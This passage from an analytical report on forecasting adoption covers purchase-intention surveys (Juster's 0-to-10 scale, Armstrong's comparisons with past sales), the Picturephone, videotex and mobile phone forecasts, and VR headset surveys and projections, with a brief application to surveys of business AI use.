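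Neighbouring questions can also shift the threshold at which people say they plan to buy. Two of Juster's groups answered the same question about their buying plans for the next twelve months, but one was also asked what it would buy if its income turned out higher or lower than expected. Juster (1964) reports in *Aggregate Intentions-Purchases Relationship* that fewer households in that group said they planned to buy, and a larger share of those that did went on to buy. Among households that planned to buy a car, 46 percent bought one within six months, compared with 39 percent in the other group. Thinking about their income had apparently made respondents more careful.

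### The 0-to-10 scale

If a yes means that the probability of buying is above an unknown threshold, the natural remedy is to ask for the probability itself. Robert Ferber and a colleague made an early attempt with a card called a "Plan-o-meter", which had "no plans at all" at 0 and "fifty-fifty" at 5. Juster (1966), in *Empirical Evidence*, objects that the question was still about plans. A household that thought it might well need a new washing machine, but had no plan to buy one, would have answered zero.

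The Census Bureau and Juster then tried a scale of chances on 192 households in a Detroit suburb in November 1963. Too many chose 5. It was the only point with a number in its description ("50-50"), and interviewers sometimes suggested it to people who couldn't decide. For the main experiment in July 1964, the designers attached odds to every point, and the bunching disappeared. Respondents estimated the prospects that someone in the family would buy each item within a given number of months, using this card:

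| Answer | Description | Stated odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Certain, practically certain | 99 in 100 |
| 9 | Almost sure | 9 in 10 |
| 8 | Very probable | 8 in 10 |
| 7 | Probable | 7 in 10 |
| 6 | Good possibility | 6 in 10 |
| 5 | Fairly good possibility | 5 in 10 |
| 4 | Fair possibility | 4 in 10 |
| 3 | Some possibility | 3 in 10 |
| 2 | Slight possibility | 2 in 10 |
| 1 | Very slight possibility | 1 in 10 |
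| 0 | No chance, almost no chance | 1 in 100 |

The same households had answered the Census Bureau's ordinary intentions questions a few days earlier, so Juster could compare the two methods. Interviewers returned in January 1965 to find out what people had bought.

The probability scale separated non-intenders who might buy from those who almost certainly wouldn't. Among 300 households that had said they didn't intend to buy a car, 180 also gave a zero chance for the next six, twelve and twenty-four months. Those 180 bought 8 cars, while the other 120, who had given at least one answer above zero, bought 24. Three-quarters of the non-intenders' purchases therefore came from households that had reported some chance of buying a car within two years. Another tenth of the sample had answered "don't know" to the intentions questions, but all of these households gave a probability.

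The probabilities explained about 17 percent of the variation between households in car purchases, while intentions explained about 9 percent. Intentions did not improve the prediction once the probabilities were included. For appliances, the probabilities predicted better by a smaller margin, and intentions still improved the prediction somewhat. One possible reason is that a household with an 80 percent chance of buying one of four appliances may have answered 8 for each of them instead of 2.

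The 17 percent may look low, but, as explained earlier, answers that separate buyers poorly from non-buyers can still predict the total well.

The average stated probability underestimated total car purchases. Respondents put their chance of buying a car within six months at 12 percent on average, but 17 percent bought one, even though a strike in the car industry had made new cars scarce. In the Detroit trial, the figures were 17 and 22 percent. Respondents also tended to buy sooner than they expected. Their answers about the next twelve months predicted purchases in the first six months better than their answers about those six months did. High answers, however, could be too high. Of the few respondents who said they were practically certain to buy a particular appliance within a year, only 23 percent had bought it after six months.

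All this evidence comes from a single half-year and only 67 car purchases. It shows that the scale identified likely buyers better. A forecaster needs the scale's average to follow rises and falls in the car market over several years, and this evidence doesn't show that it would have. Later research supports the choice of scale. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 1991 review by Day and others, based on two studies in New Zealand and several earlier ones, which concluded that Juster's scale predicted purchases substantially better than other intentions scales. Hsiao, Sun and Morwitz (2002), in *The role of stated intentions in new product purchase forecasting*, also recommend asking for probabilities instead of a yes or no.

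### Intentions against past sales

None of these tests showed that a survey helps a forecaster who already has sales figures. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether it does, using three data sets on cars, one French and two American, and a fourth on American wireless telephone service. In each case they knew what respondents had intended to buy and whether they bought it.

They turned the answers into forecasts in four ways. The first took the purchase rate for each type of answer in the previous survey and assumed it would stay the same. The second did this with just two groups, intenders and non-intenders. The third converted the answers into an average probability and subtracted the error in the previous survey's average. The fourth also allowed intenders and non-intenders to change their minds at different rates. The researchers then averaged the four forecasts.

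They used the no-change forecast as the benchmark for cars, because car purchases had no clear trend, and the halved growth trend mentioned earlier for wireless service. The table gives each method's average error as a percentage of the no-change forecast's error. Subtracting a figure from 100 gives the skill score defined earlier, in percent.

| Data | Horizon | Number of forecasts | Past sales | The four intentions methods | Their average forecast |
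|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cars, 1961–65 | 12 months | 4 | 100 | 67 | 67 |
| French cars, 1978–87 | 14 months | 10 | 100 | 73–97 | 74 |
| US cars, 1987–89 | 6 months | 3 | 100 | 48–91 | 57 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 2 months | 24 | 96 | 65–73 | 66 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 3 months | 12 | 96 | 63–69 | 64 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 6 months | 8 | 97 | 57–66 | 59 |
| US wireless, 1993–96 | 12 months | 4 | 97 | 71–82 | 74 |

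Every method forecast more accurately than the past-sales benchmark in every row, and the average forecast had an error about one-third lower than the benchmark's. The fourth method was always the most accurate or tied for most accurate, though the researchers hadn't predicted this. Someone who doesn't know in advance which method will be most accurate can average the forecasts and lose little accuracy.

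The gains were modest in absolute terms because car sales are fairly stable. About 20 percent of the French respondents bought a car each year. Extrapolation missed the number of buyers by an average of 3.3 percent, while the combined survey forecast missed it by 2.3 percent. Two of the car series contain only three or four forecasts. For wireless service, Armstrong and colleagues tested the surveys against half the growth trend but not the full trend, which may have been harder to beat.

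The only earlier study to make this comparison reached the opposite conclusion. In 1997, Lee, Elango and Schnaars tested the buying plans that the Conference Board, an American business research group, collects every month. They found very little support for using intentions, and past sales predicted purchases of cars and houses better than the plans did.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to find out why the two studies disagreed by swapping methods. When they applied one of their own methods to the Conference Board's data, past sales still gave better forecasts than intentions. Intentions still did better when they applied the earlier study's method to their own data, so the difference must lie in the data. The Conference Board surveyed about 3,000 households a month and offered only three answers (yes, no and maybe). It never went back to ask what those households had bought, so Lee and colleagues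 had to compare the households' plans with national sales figures and could not calculate separate purchase rates for intenders and non-intenders.

Sample size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the French surveys had fewer than 3,000 respondents and the wireless surveys had only 100 each. Using the same people for the forecast and the outcome may matter more. If a sample happens to include unusually many people who are about to buy a car, both its intentions and its purchases will be high, and the survey will seem to have predicted a rise that didn't occur in the country as a whole. An extrapolation of past sales can't benefit from this luck. The effect of being asked about one's plans, described earlier, may also have helped.

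Armstrong and colleagues could check for such effects only with wireless service, where they had subscription figures from a separate sample of households and for the whole market. Forecasts based on intentions were still more accurate there than forecasts based on past sales. The question remains open for cars, and the Conference Board result suggests that good forecasts of a panel's purchases may not carry over to national sales.

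### When intentions predict best, and how AI compares

Results vary between studies partly because the studies ask about different things. In *When Do Purchase Intentions Predict Sales?*, a 1997 working paper published in a journal in 2007, Morwitz, Steckel and Gupta found that intentions are more closely related to purchases for existing products than for new ones, for durable goods than for non-durable ones, and over short horizons than over long ones. Questions about a specific brand or model also predict purchases better than questions about a whole product category. In a later review, Morwitz adds other influences, including how certain people are of their intentions, how much experience they have, and whether they are considering one purchase or several.

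Other studies give a rough idea of the size of some of these differences. In Alexander's survey, people who intended to buy the newest product did so about half as often as those who intended to buy the least new one. The effect of the forecast horizon is less regular. In the wireless data, the combined forecast's error was lower than that of a no-change forecast by 34 percent at two months, 41 percent at six and 26 percent at twelve, but the twelve-month figure comes from only four forecasts.

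Surveys of AI use in business only partly meet these conditions. They come closest on the time horizon. The Census Bureau asks about the next six months, which is as short as the horizon in many of the car surveys, while the Dallas Fed asks about the next twelve, which leaves more time for plans to change. AI is close to a familiar product for some firms but a really new one for others.

The other two conditions are harder to meet. A household keeps a durable good like a car for years, but most firms pay for AI by subscription or get it as part of other software, so they can start or stop using it within a month. "AI" is also a broader category than any in Juster's study. A firm that answers no may be thinking of a chatbot and overlook the AI features in its accounting program. A survey that asked about a particular use, such as answering customers' emails, would come closer to the questions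 that worked well for cars.

Armstrong and colleagues list further conditions, from Armstrong's earlier work, under which intentions should be useful. The decision is important, respondents have a plan and can carry it out, new information is unlikely to change the plan, and the person who decides answers the survey and reports their intentions correctly. A large AI project can meet most of these conditions, but an employee's decision to try a chatbot meets hardly any. New information is a problem for both, because new models released during the six months the question covers can change what AI can do.

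Juster thought that questions about probabilities should suit companies even better than households, because companies form their expectations more systematically. Surveys that ask companies a yes-or-no question about AI lose this advantage.

Wireless service in the mid-1990s is the product in these studies most like AI, because it was a fast-growing subscription service that people could take up without much planning. Surveys predicted its growth well, but by then the researchers could correct each round of answers using actual subscriptions after the previous round.

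## Picture phones, home information services and mobile phones: forecasts before the mass market

Before a product goes on sale, forecasters have no sales data they can use to correct survey answers. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network until 1984, faced this problem with the Picturephone, home information services known as videotex, and mobile phones. It greatly overestimated demand for the Picturephone and, by most accounts, greatly underestimated it for mobile phones.

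### The Picturephone

AT&T launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a camera and a small screen, in Pittsburgh in 1970. Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, 1 million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. Digital Trends gives a lower figure for 1975 (50,000 sets in 25 cities) but the same 1 million for 1980.

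Hardly anyone subscribed to AT&T's Picturephone service. Utley's *The Perils Of Market Research* quotes a March 1972 speech in which Julius Molnar gave the results to department heads at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm. After a year and a half, Pittsburgh had eight paying customers with 30 sets. Chicago, where AT&T had offered the service at half price, had 46 customers with 166 sets. AT&T gave up marketing the Picturephone nationwide in 1973.

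AT&T had studied potential users beforehand. In a 1967 text, reprinted in Click Americana's *See the revolutionary Picturephone*, the company listed questions it wanted to answer, including which uses customers would find most important, what picture quality they needed and how often the typical customer would call. The answers could help engineers design the product, but the questions presupposed that there would be customers.

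A. Michael Noll, an engineer who later did market research at AT&T, wrote in 1992 that the company's own research had shown that people didn't want the Picturephone. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes his explanation that once top managers commit to a product, only the positive findings get through. According to the abstract of Noll's *Anatomy of a failure* (1992), customers responded favourably to the Picturephone but did not want to use it themselves. When Noll polled his lecture audiences, some people wanted to see the person they were calling, but very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video.

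If Noll is right, respondents predicted their own behaviour well and AT&T's forecasters ignored them. But Noll was an insider writing after the fact, and the lecture polls were informal.

In its own history, quoted in BizTech (2017), AT&T blamed the failure on the service's huge costs, while Noll thought cost had little to do with it. The weak response to the half-price offer in Chicago supports Noll's view. However, a discount doesn't help if the people you want to call have no Picturephone. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) uses this problem as its example of a network effect. Many people now make video calls every day, on devices they and their friends already own. A survey in 1970 could therefore have forecast demand in 1975 correctly and still have misled anyone interested in the longer term.

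### Videotex and Minitel

Videotex services sent pages of text and simple graphics to a screen in the home. In 1980 the consultancy Roger W. Hough and Associates forecast ten years of demand for Telidon, the Canadian version, on behalf of Canada's Department of Communications. According to Elton (1991), in *Forecasting the Demand for New Broadband Services*, the firm used the early growth of past products as a pattern for Telidon's, then checked the result against household spending patterns and competing products.

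Hough acknowledged that the growth patterns and spending patterns could give only an upper limit on demand, because both assumed that Telidon would succeed. Elton argues that this assumption leaves out the main uncertainty, which is whether a new service will attract any significant demand. Multiplying the forecast by the probability of success doesn't solve the problem. In Elton's example, a service has a 50 percent chance of success and would reach a demand of *D* if it succeeded. The expected demand is 0.5*D*, but the actual demand will be either about *D* or close to zero. A planner needs to know both the probability of success and the size of the market if the service succeeds.

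Videotex did not reach a mass market in most countries. When AT&T tried the service on real consumers, the cost of equipment was a problem. According to the abstract of Noll's article, these consumers showed little interest in spending money on the service.

From the early 1980s, France's state telephone administration removed the price barrier by giving subscribers a small terminal, the Minitel, for free. An electronic telephone directory was one of its first services. Millions of homes and offices had a Minitel by the end of the decade, and the network ran until 2012. Free terminals also gave companies an audience worth creating services for, so Minitel's success doesn't show how much price alone held back similar services elsewhere. Still, a survey asking French households whether they would buy a terminal could have recorded their intentions perfectly and failed to predict the mass use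 that followed.

Forecasters also misjudged what people would do with videotex. Elton recalls that its designers saw it as a way to deliver published material, but communication between users turned out to be very important. Survey respondents given a description of the original service would have been judging a different product from the one people came to use.

### Mobile phones

Utley reports that a marketing study for AT&T concluded in the autumn of 1971 that there was no market for mobile phones "at any price". There was already evidence of demand. According to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, AT&T had offered car telephones since 1946, but there were so few radio channels that customers in New York could wait many years for the service. In December 1971 AT&T submitted a technical plan to the government for a cellular network, which could serve far more people by reusing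 the same channels in many small areas.

In January 1979, AT&T began a market trial in Chicago that offered mobile phone service to 2,000 customers. The company wanted to know which kinds of business would use it and how demand depended on price. The results led to a conventional estimate that 2 percent of the population, then about 4.6 million Americans, would subscribe. Davis reports that in a survey of 27 of the first commercial systems, subscriber numbers after six months were 14 percent above the operators' original forecasts.

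The longer forecasts were much further off. Hausman (1997) reports about 42 million subscribers by the end of 1996, or 16 percent of Americans, which was eight times the share estimated from the Chicago trial. The table adds American forecasts from Hausman and from RCR Wireless' *15 YEARS OF CELLULAR SERVICE SHOWS WHAT HAS CHANGED AND WHAT HASN'T* (1999), and European and worldwide forecasts from Kelly's *Forecasting the mobile communications market* (1996). The outcome for 2000 is an estimate made that year in the White House's *The Economic Impact of Third-Generation Wireless Technology*.

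| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Subscribers forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T | Early 1980s | US, 1999: about 1 million | 42 million by end of 1996 |
| Industry analysts | 1993 | US, 1997: 25 million | 42 million by end of 1996 |
| BIS Strategic Decisions | 1991–92 | Europe, digital (GSM) only, 1995: 1.9 million | Over 7 million by mid-1995 |
| EMCI, ETCO and PA Consulting | 1991–92 | Europe, 2000: 11.5 to 20 million | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
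| Motorola | 1991–92 | World, 2000: 100 million | Over 600 million |
| Motorola, MTA-EMCI, ITU, AT&T and Ericsson | 1995 | World, 2000: 200 to 350 million | Over 600 million |

Kelly published the forecasts from 1991 and 1992 under the heading "Getting it wrong", so he may have picked the worst. He can't have picked the five in the last row that way, because he listed them before anyone knew the outcome. The highest of those five, from Ericsson, was still far too low, even though Ericsson sold mobile equipment and had good reason to hope for a large market.

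Much of the error came from misjudged growth rates, whose effects compound. One forecaster in Kelly's list expected the market to grow by 15 percent a year, but it grew by 48.8 percent a year between 1991 and 1995. Over four years, the forecast rate multiplies the number of subscribers by 1.7 and the actual rate by 4.9. Forecasts could therefore be nearly right after six months and badly wrong after ten years.

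Falling prices explain only part of the growth. Hausman analysed the thirty largest American markets from 1989 to 1993 and estimated that a 10 percent price cut raised the number of subscribers by about 5 percent. His figures also imply that subscribers would have more than tripled over those four years even if price, income and population had stayed the same. At the price sensitivity he estimated, prices would have had to fall by about 90 percent to produce the same increase. The rest of the growth came from everything else that changed, such as the prices of competing services and the spread of the product from one user to the next, and Hausman doesn't separate these causes. Kelly points to new competitors, cheap tariffs for people who made few calls, and international standards that let manufacturers produce phones in large numbers.

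### The forecast of 900,000 subscribers

According to a popular story, the consultancy McKinsey told AT&T in 1980 that the US would have only 900,000 mobile subscribers by 2000. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* gives the actual figure as 109 million and adds that AT&T decided there was little future in mobile phones. The newsletter So What? instead dates the forecast to the early 1980s and applies the 900,000 figure to the whole world.

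Hausman's article is older than either version and comes from an economist who studied the industry. It says that AT&T predicted, around the time of its break-up, that there would be about 1 million American subscribers in 1999, but it names no consultancy and cites no document. RCR Wireless, a trade publication, recalled in 1999 that many early estimates had put the number below 1 million by 1990. So someone at AT&T probably did work with a forecast of about a million. McKinsey's part in it, the exact figure and the region it covered are much less certain. A forecast of 900,000 for the US would also have been only a fifth of what the 2 percent estimate implied.

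AT&T's Chicago trial continued until 1983, and the company set up a subsidiary to build cellular networks across the country. According to Davis, that subsidiary received the first licences. This history fits badly with the claim that the forecast made AT&T abandon mobile phones. AT&T lost the business when the settlement that broke up the company assigned cellular service to the new regional telephone companies, though a low forecast may have made the loss easier to accept.

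### Why famous failures are poor evidence

People retell forecasts like these because the forecasts were so wrong. The examples therefore can't show how often forecasters make such mistakes. Suppose 100 published forecasts missed by a factor of ten or more. A book about them would look the same whether forecasters had published a total of 200 predictions or 200,000.

Authors also choose examples to suit the point they want to make. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that authors who think long-range forecasting is feasible tend to list a few prescient predictions, while those who think it is impossible list a few that failed badly. An author could likewise cite the Picturephone to show that companies overestimate new technology, or the mobile phone to show that they underestimate it.

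Some of the best-known failed predictions were never made. Phan (2022), in *10 really bad business / tech predictions*, found sources for ten predictions but lists three more as untrue, including Bill Gates's supposed remark that 640K of computer memory ought to be enough for anybody. Scientific American also found no evidence that Gates said it.

Studying only successes misleads forecasters in the opposite direction. Kohli and colleagues studied 32 consumer durables and found that an average of 8.3 years passed between completing the invention and substantial sales. Mobile phones took 13 years. Products that took longer to reach the market also tended to take longer to reach their peak sales. But they deliberately left out failures, so their averages can't help a forecaster decide whether a product that hardly anyone has bought after five years will succeed late or fail as the Picturephone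 did.

### What systematic reviews have found

A fairer test is to collect a set of forecasts first and then check all of them. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) did this with 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had described in 1967 as very likely by the end of the century. A panel of technologists and futurists judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and timely. For computers and communication, the share was about 80 percent.

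Futurists may score their own predictions more generously than an outside panel would, since they have more reason to. The futurist blog Hinesight contrasts Albright's result with the scores futurists gave their own predictions, which were about 67 percent for the blog's author and 78 percent for the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The forecasts were different, so the gap doesn't prove that the futurists were generous to themselves.

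The largest of these reviews began as a project for the US Department of Defense. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes how analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, judged 2,092 specific enough to assess, and were able to check 1,055. They checked whether each predicted event had happened and whether it had happened near the predicted time. Six of the eight forecasting methods they compared did significantly better than a theoretical random guess.

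Beating a random guess is a low standard, since a forecaster who does so could still be less accurate than the no-change forecast. The sample also leaves out more than half of the forecasts the analysts extracted, and the ones they could check may not have been typical.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013), the journal article on this research, examined nine characteristics of the forecasts. Only the method and the time horizon had a significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts that covered shorter horizons or used quantitative methods were more accurate. Expert judgement predicted the most events that eventually happened, but quantitative methods were better at predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an event too late as too early, which suggests that no single correction would work for all technology forecasts.

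These results concern technology in general, and many of the predictions were not about adoption. A 1967 prediction that two-way video telephones would be available by 1975 would have come true, although almost nobody subscribed. The good record of forecasts about computers may therefore reflect how predictable engineering progress was, and consumer surveys can add little to forecasts of that progress.

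Companies' forecasts for their own products bear more directly on adoption. *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series* (Wright and Stern, 2015) cites a 2002 survey by Khan in which marketing managers put the average accuracy of their new-product forecasts at 58 percent. They put it at 47 percent for products entering a new category and 40 percent for products new to the world. The managers were rating their own forecasts, and the figures don't show whether those forecasts were too high or too low. The figures also aren't comparable with Albright's, which are the percentages of predictions that came true. The lower accuracy for newer products is consistent, though, with Alexander's finding that people's own plans are less reliable for such products.

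Sales data from even the first few months improve forecasts a great deal. Wright and Stern used earlier products to calculate what share of first-year buyers had bought by a given week, then used that share to scale up a new product's early figures. If earlier products had attracted half of their first-year buyers by week 13, for example, the method doubles the number of buyers the new product has by then. Across 12 national launches, mostly of everyday goods and prescription drugs, its forecasts of the first-year total were off by an average of 13 percent with 13 weeks of data and 6 percent with 26. Three more complicated models were off by 27 to 30 percent with 13 weeks of data and by 9 or 10 percent with 26.

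### What a consumer survey could have caught

A consumer survey can detect that people don't want a product, but many of the errors in these forecasts had other causes.

| What forecasters got wrong | Example | Could a consumer survey have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people wanted the basic function | Few callers wanted to be seen on a Picturephone | Yes |
| Whether people would pay the launch price | Households didn't want to buy videotex equipment | Yes, if the question stated the price |
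| Later prices and quality | Mobile phones became smaller and cheaper | Only if the question described the later product |
| How many other people would join | A Picturephone needs someone to call | Partly |
| What people would use it for | Videotex users wanted to communicate with each other | Rarely, though a trial might have |
| Decisions by governments and suppliers | France gave terminals away | No |

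In his history of mobile phones, Hausman estimates that indecision by the Federal Communications Commission, the American regulator, caused a costly delay of seven to ten years in the service. A survey in 1973 could therefore have measured demand perfectly and still have given the wrong date for adoption.

For the middle rows of the table, researchers can state the missing conditions in the survey questions. They could ask respondents whether they would subscribe if the phone fitted in a pocket and cost a given amount per month, or if half the people they call already had one. This separates respondents' demand from their guesses about the future. The forecaster then has to estimate how likely each condition is, using evidence from engineers, suppliers and regulators.

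Even a trial with real customers may not predict demand reliably. Elton describes a Picturephone trial in the criminal justice system in Phoenix, Arizona. The response was encouraging, but AT&T stopped marketing the service after the trial ended. He suggests that untypical settings or unusual effort by the organisers may inflate the results of such trials. Trials also need enough participants to give people someone to communicate with, and enough time for the novelty to wear off.

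Elton was harsher about surveys of potential users, writing that there was no evidence that such surveys helped predict demand for new services. Armstrong and colleagues later found that intentions did help predict purchases, but for products already on sale. AT&T's research reportedly found little demand for either the Picturephone or the mobile phone, which was right about the Picturephone but wrong about the mobile phone. Elton expects most new services to fail at first, so research that rejected every new idea would usually be right. To show that surveys can identify the services that will succeed, researchers would need answers collected before launch for many products, including ones that failed.

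## Virtual reality headsets: buyers' plans and analysts' projections

In 2016, when the main virtual reality (VR) headsets were just going on sale, market researchers asked Americans about their plans to buy one. A VR headset covers the wearer's eyes with a screen and replaces the view of the room with a filmed or computer-generated scene. Later surveys recorded how many households owned a headset, which provides some evidence of how well the plans predicted adoption. The target dates of the long-range sales forecasts that analysts published in 2016 have also passed.

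### Two surveys from the launch year

*Reality Check* (2016), by the audience research company Nielsen, found that about 24 percent of Americans aged 18 to 54 were likely to use or buy VR within a year. Earlier in 2016, the research firm Parks Associates had found that only 5 percent of US households with broadband planned to buy a headset that year, the trade publication TWICE reported. Nielsen surveyed more than 8,000 people, and Parks surveyed 10,000 households, according to Hamilton's *How Many Consumers Actually Have VR Headsets?*.

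Much of the gap probably comes from the wording. Nielsen's 24 percent were people who thought they were likely to "use or even possibly purchase" VR. That would include someone who expected to try a friend's headset once, while Parks counted only plans to buy. TV Technology's news item *Nielsen* omitted this distinction and described the 24 percent as people likely to purchase VR within a year. Nielsen's own article uses similar words in one place.

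Nielsen also measured attitudes after showing each respondent one of 100 videos about VR, some of which came from headset manufacturers. Just over half the viewers became more likely to buy or use VR. The most effective video improved attitudes 12.5 times as much as the least effective one, so a different selection could have produced a different result. The 24 percent figure comes from people who had just watched a video about VR, which most Americans had not done.

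Enthusiasm after a demonstration doesn't always lead to a purchase. Briel, in *5% Of Consumers Who Try A VR Headset Buy One*, reports Parks' finding that 50 percent of people who tried a headset enjoyed it and made plans to buy one, but only 15 percent enjoyed it and went on to buy. (The 5 percent in the headline appears to be a mistake.)

The samples differed too. Burger's *Virtual Reality Forecast* reports that Parks found 8 percent of Millennials intended to buy a headset, more than double the share in other age groups. Leaving out people over 54, as Nielsen did, therefore raises the result, though age alone can't explain a figure as high as 24 percent. Counting individuals instead of households could raise or lower the figure. Two people who expect to share a headset count twice in a survey of individuals, but in a survey of households, one enthusiast in a family of four makes the whole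 family count as planning to buy.

A more recent survey shows how much an unusual sample can distort the answers. S&P Global's *Metaverse Survey* (2025) covered more than 4,000 online adults in eight countries, and 40 percent were interested in buying a VR headset even though sales had been weak for two years. In North America, 41.6 percent said they already used a VR headset or a similar device. If that were true of all adults, the United States alone would have more than 100 million users, but annual worldwide shipments have never exceeded 11.2 million, according to the research firm IDC (2025). S&P Global acknowledges that its sample leaned heavily towards urban Millennials and was not representative.

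### What became of the planned purchases

Parks' figures are the better test because the firm also measured ownership. In early 2016, 2 percent of broadband households owned a headset and 5 percent planned to buy one that year. By June 2017, 9 percent planned to buy one within a year, according to Digital TV News' *9% of U.S. broadband households plan to purchase a VR headset* (2017). Ownership had reached 8 percent in Parks' April 2019 report, according to Digital TV News' *8% of US broadband households own a VR headset* (2019).

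If each plan had come from a different household without a headset, and all of these households and no others had bought one, ownership would have risen by 5 + 9 = 14 percentage points, from 2 to 16 percent. It actually rose by 6 points, or 43 percent of the planned gain.

Parks did not report whether the households that planned to buy headsets were the ones that bought them, so the 43 percent can't be read as a follow-through rate. Several other things also affect the comparison.

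| Complication | Effect on the 43 percent, as an estimate of follow-through |
|---|---|
| Some households planned to buy in 2016, didn't, and planned to again in 2017 | Too low, because their plans count twice |
| Some owners planned to buy a second headset | Too low, because ownership doesn't rise |
| Some buyers had thrown away or sold their headset by 2019 | Too low |
| Some households got a headset free with a phone | Too high |
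| Some households bought without having planned to | Too high |
| Some bought in early 2017 or after mid-2018, which neither question covered | Too high |
| Parks drew different samples in different years | Either |

Some of these effects could be large. Five percent of households planned to buy a headset in 2016. If three-fifths of them still planned to in 2017, only 11 percent of households ever had a plan, and the gain in ownership would equal 55 percent of that figure. Free headsets have the opposite effect, because they raise ownership without a purchase. Samsung gave away its Gear VR, a holder that turns a phone into a headset, with many of its phones, and 52 percent of the headset owners in the 2019 report had a phone-based model.

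Even so, the data show that ownership grew much more slowly than the sum of the plans would suggest. They are also hard to reconcile with the 24 percent of people expected to use or buy a headset within a year, even under Nielsen's broad wording. In June 2017, nine months after Nielsen published its result, Parks found that fewer than 13 percent of consumers had ever experienced VR first hand, though the two populations differ.

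Nielsen also asked about Sony's PlayStation VR in a 2017 survey of more than 2,000 Americans aged 13 or older. Ten percent of people who play video games said they "definitely or probably would purchase" the headset, compared with 7 percent of the general population, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Nielsen*, or roughly 20 million people. UploadVR's *30 Million Americans Plan To Buy Sony's PSVR According To Nielsen Report* got its headline figure by applying the gamers' 10 percent to the whole US population.

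Sony had sold 915,000 of the headsets worldwide by 19 February 2017 (Sony Interactive Entertainment, *PlayStation®VR Sells through 915,000 Units Worldwide*). The total passed 2 million that December (Sony Interactive Entertainment, *PlayStation 4 Sales Surpass 70.6 Million Units Worldwide*, 2017) and reached 5 million in January 2020 (Road to VR, *5 Million PlayStation VR Units Sold, Sony Announces*). Sony therefore sold about 4.1 million in the three years after the survey. Even if Americans had bought all of them, that would be only a fifth of 20 million.

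Part of the shortfall may come from family members who were counting the same headset. The question as reported also set no deadline, so no date would prove a "probably" wrong. But a forecaster could have spotted the problem with the 30 million at once, because PlayStation VR works with a PlayStation 4 console and Sony had sold only 53.4 million of those worldwide. By January 2020 it had sold 106 million consoles, or about 21 for every headset.

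### Forecasts for the first year and the first decade

Analysts did not forecast well even one year ahead. The research firm SuperData underestimated 2016 sales of Samsung's cheap Gear VR and greatly overestimated sales of more expensive headsets. In January 2016 it expected Samsung to sell 2.5 million Gear VRs that year, Sony to sell 1.9 million headsets, and headsets that plug into a PC, such as the Oculus Rift and HTC Vive, to sell 6.6 million (Fortune, 2016). SuperData Research and Unity Technologies' *2016 Mobile Games and VR Year in Review* (2017) gives 4.5 million for the Gear VR and ranks PlayStation VR ahead of all other headsets that don't use a phone. Sony had sold fewer than a million, so the Rift and the Vive together must have sold fewer than two million.

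Deloitte was more cautious and predicted sales of 2.5 million headsets and $1 billion in revenue for 2016. It warned that VR might require changes in behaviour that most people don't want to make, which is part of the definition of a really new product. That warning has proved much more accurate than the forecast, which was too low. Revenue was $1.8 billion, and the Gear VR alone outsold Deloitte's estimate for all headsets.

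Longer-term forecasts from the same period were far too high. Gaudiosi (2016) reported in *Over 200 Million VR Headsets to be Sold by 2020* that the research firm Tractica expected more than 200 million headsets to be sold by 2020. Shipments from 2016 to 2020 were no more than 11.2 million a year, so they can't have exceeded 56 million in total, although IDC and Tractica may have treated the simplest phone holders differently.

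The best-known forecast came from the investment bank Goldman Sachs in January 2016. It covered VR and augmented reality (AR), which adds digital images to the wearer's view of the real world. In the bank's base case, companies would ship 125 million headsets a year by 2025, and the market would be worth $80 billion. Goldman Sachs' *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016) compares that market value to the size of the desktop PC market at the time. The bank also published slow and fast cases.

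| Goldman Sachs' forecast for 2025 | Slow case | Base case | Fast case | Approximate outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware revenue | $15 billion | $45 billion | $110 billion | $3 billion, at an assumed $500 per headset |
| Software revenue | $8 billion | $35 billion | $72 billion | $12 billion, including services |
| Total | $23 billion | $80 billion | $182 billion | $15 billion |
| Headsets shipped | – | 125 million | – | 5.5 million |

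A fair comparison has to count the products Goldman Sachs meant. Its examples of AR devices were headsets and glasses that show the wearer an image, such as Microsoft's HoloLens and Google Glass, and its list of components included displays and lenses. The comparison should therefore include glasses with a display but not those with only a camera, speakers and a microphone.

The figure of 5.5 million devices with a display is calculated from IDC's growth rates and market shares. IDC uses the term mixed reality for headsets such as Meta's Quest 3 that can also show the wearer's surroundings. In December 2025, *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports* (Llamas and Ubrani, 2025) projected that shipments of virtual and mixed reality headsets would fall by 42.8 percent that year. It projected that shipments of all other devices, including glasses without a display,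 would grow by 211.2 percent, and that the total would grow by 41.6 percent to 14.5 million. These projections imply shipments of about 3.9 million virtual and mixed reality headsets. IDC's later figures imply that those were about 71 percent of all devices with a display, which gives 5.5 million.

Shipments were thus about 4 percent of Goldman Sachs' base case. Revenue can be compared only roughly. IDC's *From Gaming to Gaining* (2025) put 2025 spending on apps, services and related technologies at nearly $12 billion, but that category may be broader than the bank's software forecast. Software revenue may have exceeded the bank's slow case. Hardware revenue certainly fell short of the slow case's $15 billion, because 5.5 million headsets would have had to cost about $2,700 each to reach it.

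Goldman Sachs tried to be careful by assuming that headsets would spread far more slowly than smartphones or tablets, but both of those were great successes. Like those in Hough's videotex forecast, its scenarios differed in how large the market would become and left out the possibility that it would stay small, so even the slow scenario was too optimistic.

### Five forecasts for 2026

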